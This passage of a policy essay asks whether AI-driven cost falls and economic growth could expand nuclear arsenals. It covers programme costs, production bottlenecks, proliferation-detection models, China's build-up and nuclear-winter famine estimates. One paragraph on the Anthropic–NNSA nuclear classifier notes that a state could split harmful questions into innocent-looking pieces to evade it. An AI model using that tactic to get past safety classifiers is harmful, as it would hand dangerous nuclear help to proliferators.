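| 12 Columbia submarines | $126.4 billion | $146.4 billion | 16% |
| Air-launched nuclear cruise missile | $9.8 billion | $11.8 billion | 20% |
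| Main building of the uranium plant | $4.73 billion | $7.45 billion | 58% |
| Lithium plant | $0.9–1.5 billion | $6 billion | 4 to 7 times the earlier figure |

The figures for Sentinel, which will replace the ICBMs now in American silos, come from a July 2024 Pentagon review that compared the cost with a 2020 estimate. Most of the increase came from silos, launch centres and converting old sites, not from the missile itself. The Air Force has since restructured the programme, and it expected a new estimate in the summer of 2026. The submarine and cruise missile estimates rose quickly, over only two years, though some of each rise may be inflation.

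Shipyards limit how quickly a state can add submarines. Only two American yards build nuclear-powered submarines, and the Navy expects its first Columbia boat by the end of 2028. A yard that delivered one boat a year would add 128 warheads a year if every missile were fully loaded. Liang reports that an official told Congress in April that the Navy may buy 15 boats instead of the planned 12. A bigger order won't speed up the early deliveries, though. Silos should be quicker to build. Roger Wicker, the Senate committee's chairman, noted at the May hearing that China has rapidly built hundreds of them. A determined state could therefore probably build faster than the American record suggests.

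### Staff, tests and permits

Skilled people are scarce because the work needs unusual training and a security clearance. Reed told the hearing that NNSA had about 2,000 trained nuclear staff at the start of the Trump administration and that they were very hard to recruit. He said the administration dismissed hundreds of them in 2025. He also said he had met one employee whom NNSA dismissed and then called back within about a week because it could not secure the material at her site without her.

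Nuclear testing matters more for new designs than for extra copies of old ones. The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992. Reed said that the heads of NNSA and its laboratories had certified for 25 consecutive years that they had no technical need for one. President Trump announced in October 2025 that testing would resume on an equal basis with other nuclear powers, but Beck's memo left the next steps undecided. A lack of testing would hardly slow states that built only proven warheads. But a state that used AI to design a cheaper warhead might be reluctant to rely on that warhead without testing it.

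Environmental and safety rules slow construction, though governments can change them. In September 2024 a judge ruled that NNSA had not properly studied the environmental effects of making pits at two sites. The agency had to write a new study and hold public hearings, which took place in May 2026. *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings* (Liang, 2026) reports that Beck told senators he had raised the 2026 forecast for Los Alamos after brainstorming with experts and changing the "regulatory environment" there. Spaulding and Asplund accuse NNSA of cutting corners on safety. Less regulation can also reduce production if it leads to an accident. The plutonium plant at Los Alamos shut down for several years after a near miss in 2011, when staff mishandled plutonium rods for a photograph.

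These limits are not permanent. Rocky Flats once made as many plutonium pits in a month as the United States now plans to make in a year. A government that felt threatened enough could waive permits, train staff and build several plants at once, but it would probably still need years before those plants produced their first warheads. AI would matter most if it could shorten that wait or lower the price of each plant and missile.

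### Pimpale's case for a tenfold fall in cost

Pimpale's forecast does not depend on any progress in robotics. He argues that much of the price of a missile or satellite pays for mental work by the engineers who design it, the analysts who check it, and the lawyers, accountants and compliance staff who produce the paperwork. If AI does most of that work, the price should fall sharply.

Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, and overheads such as finance, legal work and sales another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% is the direct cost of what they sell, which includes technicians, materials and bought-in parts as well as more engineers. Pimpale thinks the parts could get cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000,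 although the camera, housing and processor inside may cost only a few thousand. He expects even larger savings in defence, because secrecy rules create more paperwork and workers with security clearances are expensive, whereas a government would have to clear an AI system only once.

How far the price can fall depends on the costs that AI leaves alone. If AI makes a share *s* of the cost *k* times cheaper and doesn't change the rest, the price falls by this factor:

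1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

If AI takes over a share *s* of costs, the price can fall by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), even if the AI is free. For example, eliminating 60% of costs leaves 40%, so the price falls 2.5-fold. Eliminating all research and overhead costs would cut the prices of the two launch companies' products by a factor of roughly two to three.

| Share of cost that AI can take over | Price fall if that share becomes 10 times cheaper | Price fall if it becomes free | How much cheaper the rest must get for a tenfold fall, if that share is free |
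|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 5-fold |
| 60% | 2.2-fold | 2.5-fold | 4-fold |
| 70% | 2.7-fold | 3.3-fold | 3-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 10-fold | No further fall |

A tenfold cut therefore also requires much cheaper physical production. Some production costs are for mental work, both inside the company and at its suppliers. But the company with the smaller production costs would have to cut them by about two thirds, and the other by four fifths. Materials, machinery, energy and manual labor seem likely to take up too much of that spending for cheaper mental work alone to achieve these cuts.

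The two companies may also be a poor guide to nuclear forces. Both are young firms still developing new rockets, so research takes an unusually large share of their spending. Submarines and silos need far more steel, concrete and construction work than rockets do. Research is also mostly a one-off cost, while the cost of an arsenal of thousands depends mainly on the price of making each weapon. If a missile costs $10 billion to develop and $50 million to make, development adds $100 million to the price of each of 100 missiles, and free research would cut that price by two thirds. With 10,000 missiles, development adds only $1 million to each, and free research would save about 2%. AI could therefore make small numbers of new weapons much cheaper without making a huge arsenal much more affordable.

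The overruns partly support Pimpale's argument, because GAO traces many of them to poor management, and AI could plausibly help with schedules, designs and contracts. At the Pentagon's 2020 estimate, Sentinel would cost 45% less than at the later one. But better planning prevents waste only if managers act on it, and a contractor with few competitors may keep part of any saving as profit.

Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, concedes a related limit on speed, which is that a development programme eventually has to wait for people to run experiments and report the results, however capable AI becomes. A rocket engine, for example, still has to fire on a test stand. Robots could run more tests in parallel, but somebody has to build the stands first.

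On this evidence, the price of missiles and satellites could plausibly fall by a factor of two or three by the mid-2030s. The same budget would then buy two or three times as many weapons, if factories could make them. A fall by a factor of ten would probably require robots that can do most factory and construction work, including making more robots and factories.

### AI and robots at work in 2026

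AI has advanced furthest in software. It often finishes programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is close to what Pimpale's essay forecast for the early 2030s. Missiles, satellites and factories all depend on software, so this already saves money.

The gains in hardware design are narrower. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) reports that chip companies use AI to lay out circuits and that NASA has begun to use it for parts of complex engineered systems. AI developers are also training their models on electrical engineering and 3D modelling. Pimpale writes in his essay that AI is poor at reasoning about physical objects, but he attributes this to a lack of training data and expects rapid improvement once companies pay for more.

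The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, more than half of them in China. Most industrial robots repeat a fixed set of movements, which suits a plant that makes thousands of identical cars. A weapons plant that makes a few dozen pits a year and handles radioactive material behind protective barriers has much less repetitive work. More adaptable robots could help there by keeping people away from radiation, but they would need the same safety approvals as other equipment, and Los Alamos has had trouble even buying enough sealed workstations.

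At the American weapons laboratories, AI is mainly a research tool. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at all three laboratories. Later that year, Generous and his co-authors at Los Alamos wrote that the country still had little ability to use the most powerful models for its most important defence needs, because it lacked the computers and its procurement was slow. They proposed an "AI Factory for Defense Science" in which many AI agents would generate and test ideas. They also recommended a separate organisation free from the laboratories' old habits.

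Their best examples of speed come from outside the weapons programme. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations, and the physics is similar to that in weapons modelling. Another system found nearly 400,000 potentially stable materials, compared with about 2,500 a year by older methods. These are large gains in calculation, but someone still has to make and test anything designed by computer. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to an existing warhead typically take a decade. Beck attributed the higher forecast for Los Alamos to experts' ideas and regulatory changes, not AI.

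### Would AI help new states get the bomb?

A state seeking its first nuclear weapons needs only a few, so the price of each matters less than it does to a state that wants thousands more. But it usually has to hide its programme from inspectors and from rivals who might bomb it. AI could replace scarce experts and help a government conceal the programme, but it could also help others detect it.

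In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, David Allison and Stephen Herzog give each side of the race between concealment and detection a score. The gap between the two scores is the Relative Advantage Index:

Relative Advantage Index = concealment score − detection score

Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, in arbitrary units, so the index begins at −30, with detection well ahead. Concealment grows quickly at first and then levels off near a ceiling of 120. Detection improves in jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade inspections after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In the standard case, detection gains five points in year three and four more in year seven.

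The index then sets the chance that outsiders discover a secret programme. In the standard version with a 10% minimum, the chance is 98% when detection leads by ten points, 55% when the scores are equal and 12% when concealment leads by ten. In the model, detectors therefore go quite suddenly from catching nearly everyone to catching hardly anyone.

Finally, Allison and Herzog assume that some state makes a secret attempt about once every 20 years. They arrive at this by giving each of roughly ten technically advanced states a 0.5% chance a year. In some versions, attempts become up to four times as frequent once concealment is far ahead, because more states are tempted. Other versions add a crash programme of better detection, with gains of 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six. The results are the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years:

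| How fast concealment technology initially doubles | Standard detection | Better detection | Standard detection, more states tempted | Better detection, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection nearly eliminates the risk if concealment improves slowly, but does little if concealment improves very fast. In the second case, Allison and Herzog recommend controls on the technology and efforts to reduce states' desire for nuclear weapons.

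These results follow almost directly from the assumed growth rates, which determine when concealment overtakes detection. Without the extra temptation, the expected number of undetected attempts is close to 4.5% multiplied by the number of years in which concealment is ahead. With standard detection, concealment is ahead for about 3.7 years in the slow case, 5.6 in the middle case and 8.9 in the fast case. The fast case takes its seven-month doubling time from general AI progress, but there is no good reason to think that hiding a large industrial plant gets easier at the same pace.

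The model also caps concealment at 120 and even the improved detectors at 82, so concealment must eventually exceed detection. If concealment were capped at 80, the improved detectors would stay ahead from year six however fast AI advanced. According to the paper, raising the minimum chance of discovery from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but its equation implies a fall of only about 6%. Allison and Herzog rightly present the model as a way to organise the argument, not as a forecast.

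The strongest reason for doubt is that a new nuclear state still needs fissile material. Making it requires large facilities or produces detectable emissions, so inspectors concentrate on it. AI advice might help a state plan or hide a plant, but the state would still have to buy equipment, build the site and run it without a leak. Assembling a finished weapon is much harder to observe, so AI would be most dangerous in a country that already had the material.

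Politics has also held back many countries that have the skills. About ten states know the whole process for producing nuclear fuel but have not built weapons. Some rely on an ally's protection, and others fear sanctions or an attack. A government that loses confidence in its ally might start a weapons programme whether or not it has advanced AI. Better technology would help it build the weapons but would probably have little effect on its decision to do so. Some researchers also doubt that governments with weak institutions could adopt the new tools quickly. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is already in everyday commercial use, so many states will have people who know how to apply it.

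The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, is also applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections. Intelligence agencies use software to look for suspicious purchases in trade and financial records, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. These systems could find a secret site early, but validation, commercial secrecy and objections from the inspected states can delay them for years, while companies improve general-purpose AI much faster.

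AI developers and the American government have started to restrict the nuclear advice that chatbots give. In August 2025 Anthropic and NNSA announced a classifier, a program that separates harmful nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. It was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, and Anthropic began running it on conversations with Claude. NNSA's help was important because much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so a company can't easily judge which answers would be dangerous. However, a good score on test questions doesn't show how well the classifier would work against a government that patiently splits its questions into innocent-looking pieces.

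Such a government could also use a different model. Generous and colleagues warn that safeguards on AI models are brittle, that freely downloadable models are not far behind the best commercial ones, and that the United States cannot control what foreign developers release. Chatbot safeguards may stop amateurs and slow some states, but controls on fissile material are harder to get around.

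## Do richer countries build more nuclear weapons?

Economic growth and cheaper production would lead to larger arsenals only if governments chose to spend the extra money on nuclear weapons. The record since 1945 suggests that they don't do so automatically. Wealth seems to help a country get its first bomb, but it doesn't predict well how many bombs the country then builds.

### Growth without more warheads

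The world had over 70,000 nuclear warheads at the Cold War peak in the mid-1980s and 12,187 in January 2026. Over the same period, the world economy roughly tripled in size after inflation, so the number of warheads per dollar of world output fell by about 94%. If arsenals had grown as fast as the economy, there would now be more than 200,000 warheads.

This fall mostly reflects decisions by the United States and Russia, which still own about 86% of all warheads. *Racing Towards Risk* (Caughley, 2025) puts the American peak at 31,000 weapons in 1967 and the Soviet peak at about 40,000 in 1986. The American economy is now about five times as large as it was in 1967, but the country's stockpile is 88% smaller. Both grew between 1945 and 1967, so someone looking only at those years might have concluded that a richer America would always build more weapons.

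The Soviet Union added thousands of warheads in the 1970s and 1980s while its economic growth slowed. Russia's economy then collapsed in the 1990s, so a shortage of money may explain some of its cuts, but it can't explain the American ones. Caughley links the decline in both arsenals to arms control agreements and unilateral reductions between 1987 and 2011.

### Comparing countries

The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's military stockpile of nuclear warheads is about a fifth larger. Treaties that set equal limits explain part of this. But no treaty limits the arsenals of India and Pakistan, and they are also close in size. India has 190 warheads and Pakistan has 170, although India's economy is about ten times as large.

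Japan and Germany have economies of more than $4 trillion each and no nuclear weapons. If either spent 0.3% of GDP on them, as the United States does, it would spend at least $12 billion a year. That could sustain about 1,200 warheads at $10 million each per year, or about 460 at the American average of $26 million. Both countries have instead joined the NPT and rely on American protection.

Poor countries have also managed to build the bomb. In Arms Control Wonk's *Bombs and Dollars* (2017), Joshua Pollack compared the GDP of ten states in the year each first tested a nuclear device or, by his reading of the scholarship, could have done so:

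| Country and year | GDP, billions of 1990 dollars |
|---|---|
| United States, 1945 | 1,645 |
| India, 1974 | 500 |
| Soviet Union, 1949 | 466 |
| China, 1964 | 450 |
| United Kingdom, 1952 | 358 |
| France, 1960 | 345 |
| Pakistan, 1998 | 139 |
| South Africa, 1978 | 116 |
| North Korea, 2006 | 25 |
| Israel, 1967 | 17 |

The American economy of 1945 was almost 100 times the size of Israel's in 1967. Some of the dates are debatable. Pakistan, for example, probably had a usable device in the 1980s, but moving a date by a decade would not change the overall pattern much. Pollack used total GDP instead of GDP per person because a government can concentrate the whole country's resources on one project. China in 1964 was the poorest of the ten per person, but its total economy was large.

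Leaders have often explained their choices about nuclear weapons by the threats they faced. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes a former Brazilian navy minister: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." It also quotes Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who said in 1974 that his country would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if its conventional weapons were good enough. Pakistan went ahead with a nuclear programme despite the cost.

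### Statistical studies of wealth and the bomb

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that proliferation was strongly associated with economic development, outside threats, the lack of a great power's protection and weak ties to the world economy. Their dataset separates three stages on the way to a nuclear weapon, which researchers usually call exploring, pursuing and acquiring. They used hazard models, which estimate how a factor changes a country's chance of taking a step in a given year if it has not already done so, and a second method that compares the chances of being at each stage.

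This result is compatible with Pollack's table, because development may matter mainly up to a threshold. Once a country has enough engineers and factories, doubling its income may do little to raise its chance of getting the bomb. In *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) summarise earlier research as finding that states were more likely to get the bomb if they were above a certain level of industrial capacity, had intense rivalries, or received help from a more advanced nuclear state.

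However, the statistical evidence is weak. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell 2016) tested 31 variables that earlier studies had found significant. The tests included checking whether results held when the other variables in the model changed, and whether a model fitted to some of the cases could predict the rest. Most of the variables did not explain the existing pattern well, and even more failed to improve predictions. Only ten countries have ever built the bomb, so dozens of different explanations can fit the data.

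Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, largely agree with Bell, including his conclusion that a weak correlation does not prove a factor is unimportant. The factor may just be badly measured. For example, many studies use a country's volume of trade to measure how much its leaders want to join the world economy, but South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, chose to join it in 1964, when his country still traded very little. Solingen and Malnight argue that since the 1970s, decisions to give up nuclear weapons have been closely linked to decisions to embrace the global economy. If they are right, it matters how a country gets rich. A government that depends on foreign trade and investment has a lot to lose from sanctions, while one whose growth came from its own robots might have less.

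All these studies concern whether a country gets the bomb. The closest evidence on what it builds afterwards comes from *The Determinants of Nuclear Force Structure* (Gartzke, Kaplow and Mehta, 2014), which examined the aircraft, missiles and other launchers that nine nuclear states fielded between 1950 and 2000. States with more resources and more allies had more diverse forces. States under severe conventional threat had less diverse forces, presumably because they needed the money for ordinary weapons. The diversity of rivals' forces made no clear difference. Richer nuclear states therefore seem to build more kinds of launcher, but this doesn't mean they build more warheads, and nine countries are a small sample.

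### What decides the number

A government usually starts from what it wants the weapons to do. Suppose it wants to hit *T* targets after suffering a first strike, with one warhead for each. If a share *s* of its warheads survives the strike and a share *d* of the survivors gets past the enemy's defences, the number it needs is:

*N* = *T* / (*s* × *d*)

Forsyth (2012), in *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals*, gives the example of a state with 100 weapons that loses half of them to a surprise attack. It can still strike back about 50 times, and he estimates that a single 300-kiloton weapon above London would kill about 240,000 people instantly. For the same 50 targets, the required arsenal changes as follows:

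| Share of warheads that survives | No defences | Defences stop half | Defences stop 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56 | 111 | 278 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| 10% | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The formula does not include national income, so a state whose warheads would mostly survive an attack and get through missile defenses needs few of them, however rich it is.

The number of targets is a matter of judgement. Payne (2016) quotes a commentator who guessed in 1961 that the prospect of losing about ten cities would deter the Soviet Union, but admitted that nobody knew. Payne also describes a more recent proposal for 400 to 500 American warheads, aimed at the power grid and other sites that Russia would need for its industry to recover.

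Demand can grow much further when the targets are the enemy's weapons. If two rivals have single-warhead missiles in silos, and each wants two warheads for every silo on the other side, each needs twice as many missiles as the other, which is impossible. AEI's *To Deter and Assure*, which argues for a larger American force, says that planners set today's requirements without expecting to face two nuclear peers, Russia and China. But states don't always respond to their rivals this way. An article in War on the Rocks points out that China kept a small force for decades while the American and Soviet arsenals were far larger.

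Weak conventional forces can also increase demand for nuclear weapons. According to *A Primer on Analyzing Nuclear Competitions* (2019), the United States relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s because it saw its conventional forces as inferior, and Russia has relied on them to make up for conventional weakness since the Soviet collapse. President Eisenhower feared that matching the Soviet army in Europe would ruin the American economy, and Cato Institute (2013) describes his "New Look" strategy as a way to protect allies cheaply with nuclear weapons. A state that uses nuclear weapons as a cheaper substitute for an army might need fewer of them as it gets richer.

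The New Look also favoured the Air Force, whose bombers carried most of the weapons. A service that gains money and influence from weapons has reason to ask for more of them. Kristensen and Korda list corporate lobbying and media hype among the causes of nuclear modernisation today. Some governments also want nuclear weapons for prestige. Acton and Panda report in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* that politicians and officials in some nuclear states believe the weapons bring status, bargaining power and influence in international institutions.

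Treaties, by contrast, discourage countries from building nuclear weapons, though it is hard to say how strongly. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that countries that didn't want the bomb joined readily, so a simple comparison of members with non-members would exaggerate the treaty's effect. The effect of American-Russian treaties is easier to see because they set numerical limits, although both governments may have accepted those limits because they already wanted fewer weapons.

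Kristensen and Korda suggest that the most important cause of modernisation may be the wish to keep a secure second-strike capability as rivals improve their weapons and defences. This is an expert judgement, not a statistical result, but it fits the formula and much of what China has built.

### China's build-up

China had about 320 warheads in early 2020 and about 620 in January 2026. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has more ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States. They also cite a US Defense Department assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. China is also developing new submarines and a new bomber.

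China's recent nuclear build-up is the strongest evidence that wealth matters, because the country had become much richer before the build-up began. A similar programme would have been difficult in the 1960s, when China was poor. But the Chinese economy grew more than tenfold between 1990 and 2020 while the arsenal stayed in the low hundreds. The arsenal then nearly doubled in six years, while the economy grew by about a third.

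Growth made China's silo build-up easier but does not by itself explain why it started when it did. A rough calculation suggests that China could have paid for the silos much earlier. At the American price of about $100 million for a silo and its missile, 300 would cost $30 billion, or $5 billion a year for six years, and Chinese costs are probably lower. The annual cost is about 0.03% of China's GDP today. In 2005 it would have been about 0.2%, still less than the share of GDP the United States now spends on nuclear weapons. However, the Chinese armed forces also needed modern ships and aircraft in 2005, and growth may have mattered because it let the government pay for those first.

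China's fear that its forces wouldn't survive an attack explains more of what it has chosen to build. An attacker sending two warheads at each of 300 silos would need 600, about a third of the warheads the United States has deployed, and might have to hit empty silos because it couldn't tell which held missiles. China is also building an early-warning system, has put longer-range missiles on its submarines, and in 2021 tested a weapon that might be able to approach from unexpected directions and avoid early-warning sensors. Kristensen and Korda think China has put multiple warheads on fewer missiles than it could have, and on none of those in the new silo fields. A state that wanted as many warheads as possible would probably have loaded each missile with as many as it could carry.

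The timing again fits this explanation poorly. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, almost two decades before the Chinese build-up, and President Trump announced Golden Dome in January 2025, after China had built its silo fields. Supporters can reply that China was responding to gradual improvements in American sensors and precision weapons, and to a worsening political relationship. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test.

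Others think China mainly wants status. ORCA's *China's Nuclear Buildup Has Nothing to Do with Security*, an opinion article, quotes President Xi Jinping calling the force that controls the missiles a "strategic pillar of China's great power status". The military parade of September 2025 displayed several nuclear systems for the first time, which fits this explanation but also fits deterrence, since a weapon deters only if the enemy knows about it. If China wanted equal status above all, it would probably aim for as many warheads as the United States or Russia. Kristensen and Korda think it could have at least as many ICBMs as either country by about 2030, but they expect its warhead stockpile to remain much smaller. American intelligence agencies suggest that China will try to rival the other two within a decade, but Caughley notes that China strenuously denies this.

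China's motives remain uncertain, and Perry World House thinks a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July 2026 highlighted that uncertainty. On the present evidence, fear about survival best explains the choice of weapons, wealth made them easy to afford, and the desire for status may have added to demand. If China rapidly built more warheads than it needs to retaliate, that would be evidence that status matters more.

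### France and Britain

In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal, now about 290 warheads, and adopt "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states. France also plans two more squadrons of nuclear-capable Rafale aircraft by 2035. The French economy had been growing slowly, and the government had a large budget deficit. Russia's war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection are much more likely causes of the buildup than rising income.

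Britain made a similar choice in a worse economic position. In 2021 it raised the limit on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260, just after the pandemic had shrunk its economy by about a tenth. Both increases are small enough to fit within an existing defence budget, so they are weak evidence of whether a European state would build thousands of weapons if it could afford to.

### Could technology make wealth matter more?

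A state will build as many weapons as it wants or as many as it can afford, whichever is fewer. Since the late 1960s, most nuclear states seem to have wanted fewer than they could afford, so extra income made little difference. It might make a large difference if they suddenly wanted many more, so the historical record is a limited guide to that situation.

*9 mistakes to avoid when thinking about nuclear risk* (Aird, 2021) mentions that new technology might lead states to expand their arsenals by making weapons cheaper or by threatening deterrence at today's arsenal sizes. In the example with 50 targets, the required arsenal rises from 100 to 2,500 warheads if the share that survives an attack falls from 50% to 10% and defences stop 80% of the survivors. A poor state could not afford that many, but a state whose economy had grown tenfold might be able to.

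The early Cold War offers some support. The United States built most of its 31,000 weapons while it depended on vulnerable bombers, and its stockpile began to shrink after submarines made retaliation more secure. But the Soviet arsenal kept growing for about two decades after the Soviet Union had its own missile submarines. A state that fears for its missiles can also respond more cheaply by moving them more often, hiding them better, building decoys or putting them on higher alert. Extra warheads on the same launchers won't help if an enemy can find every launcher.

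Aird thought it unlikely that any state would double its arsenal in the coming decades, though he put the chance above 1% and perhaps above 10%. That estimate now looks too low, because China has increased its stockpile by about three quarters since he wrote. A plausible reason for the increase is that China feared for the survival of its nuclear forces.

The end of New START will help test whether countries with spare wealth turn it into weapons once they have a reason to. If they do, the United States should expand its arsenal much more than Russia now that neither faces a legal limit. Atlantic Council (2026) notes that the latest American defence strategy doesn't mention the treaty and leaves the future size of the force open. Loading reserve warheads onto existing missiles would be weak evidence, because it costs so little that Russia could do the same. Orders for many more submarines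 and silos, or for much higher plutonium pit production, would be stronger evidence, especially if officials cited new threats to American forces as the reason.

It would also help to see which countries expand their arsenals first. If fear leads countries to spend their wealth on nuclear weapons, those whose forces have become easier to find or intercept should build up before equally rich countries whose forces remain secure, and the richer of the threatened countries should build more. India may be worth watching, because its economy is growing quickly and its planners increasingly focus on China. So far its arsenal has grown only slowly. If that continued while its economy doubled and its forces became more vulnerable, the case that new technology will lead countries to spend their growing wealth on warheads would look much weaker.

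## How much worse would a war with far larger arsenals be?

A war with ten times as many warheads would probably kill far fewer than ten times as many people. An attacker aiming at cities would hit the largest first, so each additional warhead would kill fewer people and burn less. Fallout depends instead on how many warheads explode near the ground, and famine depends on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, an amount scientists still dispute.

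### Blast, fire and fallout

The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of 15,000 tonnes of TNT (15 kilotons) and burned about 13 square kilometres. Nuclear winter researchers estimate from this that a 100-kiloton warhead, a common size on Western submarines, would burn about 87 square kilometres. In their scenarios for a war between India and Pakistan, 250 such warheads kill 127 million people directly and 500 kill 164 million, so doubling the number of warheads raises direct deaths by only 29%.

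If deaths kept rising at this rate, they would be proportional to the number of warheads raised to the power 0.37. Ten times as many warheads would kill about 2.3 times as many people, and a hundred times as many would kill about 5.5 times as many. The researchers' largest scenario fits this rule quite well. It involves 4,400 warheads, which is 8.8 times as many as in the larger Indian-Pakistani war, and causes 360 million direct deaths, which is 2.2 times as many. By this rule, 44,000 warheads would kill about 840 million people, and 440,000 would kill about 2 billion. These estimates are very rough, because the scenarios involve different countries and the warheads in a real war would not be aimed only at cities.

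Extra warheads also tend to hit areas that other warheads have already hit. In the late 1980s Brian Bush, Richard Small and colleagues examined a hypothetical Soviet attack on 3,030 American military bases, refineries, harbours and similar sites, with a 500-kiloton warhead for each. The damage overlapped so much that there were only 348 separate target areas. Although no warhead was aimed at a city as such, the attack would have destroyed half of the country's urban area.

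Fallout comes mainly from explosions near the ground, which suck up soil and make it radioactive. Attackers would use explosions near the ground against silos and other hardened targets, but would explode most of the warheads aimed at cities at high altitude, where the blast spreads further. If states put their additional missiles in silos, attacking those silos would produce much more fallout, even if it killed few people immediately. Radiation from fallout drops to survivable levels within weeks, so simple shelters would save many people downwind.

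Damage to infrastructure probably levels off sooner. A country has far fewer major power stations, refineries and ports than towns, and the proposal Payne described would have used only 400 to 500 warheads to keep Russian industry from recovering. But the effects could spread well beyond the countries at war. By one estimate, losing fertiliser, pesticides and other supplies could cut harvests by up to 70%, and part of that loss would add to any caused by cooling.

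### Soot and famine

Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow if burning cities sent large amounts of black smoke into the stratosphere. Sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it higher, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air, so it could stay there for years. The ground below would become darker, colder and drier. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose this way and lasted for months, though it contained at most 20,000 tonnes of soot.

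*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) summarises the main estimates of the famine that nuclear war would cause. In 2022 Xia, Robock and colleagues fed the results of climate simulations into models of crops, fisheries and livestock. The first five scenarios below are wars between India and Pakistan. The last involves attacks on the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

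| Warheads used | Yield of each | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 kilotons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 kilotons | 27 million tonnes | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
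| 500 | 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war, the world's main crops would supply 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. The loss would reach about 50% with 47 million tonnes of soot and 90% with 150 million. Robock and colleagues now estimate that the largest war would cause about 6 billion famine deaths, assuming each survivor gets enough food for normal physical activity.

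These death tolls assume that international food trade stops, that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and that each country feeds as many people as it can while the rest starve. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could still feed everyone if countries shared food equally, wasted none and gave all edible animal feed to people. With 150 million tonnes, the same measures would provide only about 1,080 of the roughly 1,900 calories a day that each person needs to survive. That would be enough to keep at most 57% of people alive, unless they found new sources of food.

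The models also leave out the loss of fertiliser, seeds, transport and workers, as well as fallout and any breakdown of social order. Robock and colleagues therefore think the models probably underestimate the harm. On the other hand, the models include few of the ways farmers might adapt, such as planting hardier crops.

Soot also damages the ozone layer, which lets in more ultraviolet radiation, but more soot does not always mean more skin cancer deaths. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 5 million tonnes of soot would cause up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century. With 150 million tonnes, skin cancer deaths would fall by about 17,000 because the smoke would at first block so much sunlight. Both numbers are tiny compared with the deaths from famine. The paper assumes that people would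 spend as much time outdoors as before, and it does not estimate the damage to crops and animals, which could matter more.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world, but they disagree about whether burning cities would put it there. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the main threats to humanity's survival, contrasts the famine estimates with the work of Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, who expect much less soot and milder effects. In one of their simulations, about 6% of the soot from the fires reached the stratosphere, whereas the nuclear winter researchers generally assume 80%.

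The Los Alamos work simulated dry smoke, which is one of its weaknesses. Water vapour releases heat as it condenses, which makes a plume rise higher. Later simulations that included this effect found that a relative humidity of about 50% could be enough to carry soot into the stratosphere, and most places are at least that humid for most of the year. But humidity matters only if there is a firestorm, in which many fires merge into one and draw in air from all sides. Reisner's team thinks a firestorm is unlikely, but they modelled only small weapons, and outsiders can't easily get their code and data to check the result.

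A small group of researchers has produced most of the alarming results on nuclear winter, often from the same climate simulations, and critics say the group overestimates how much of a modern city would burn. Independent groups have found similar cooling when they started with similar amounts of soot, but their results don't show how much soot a war would produce.

Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly expected severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. Severe cooling could starve the attacker's own population even after a successful first strike, which would undermine a strategy that the laboratories' weapons serve. Ross also says that many of the university scientists began this work because they worried about the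 arms race. Both sides' motives are a reason to want independent checks, but they don't show who is right about the fires.

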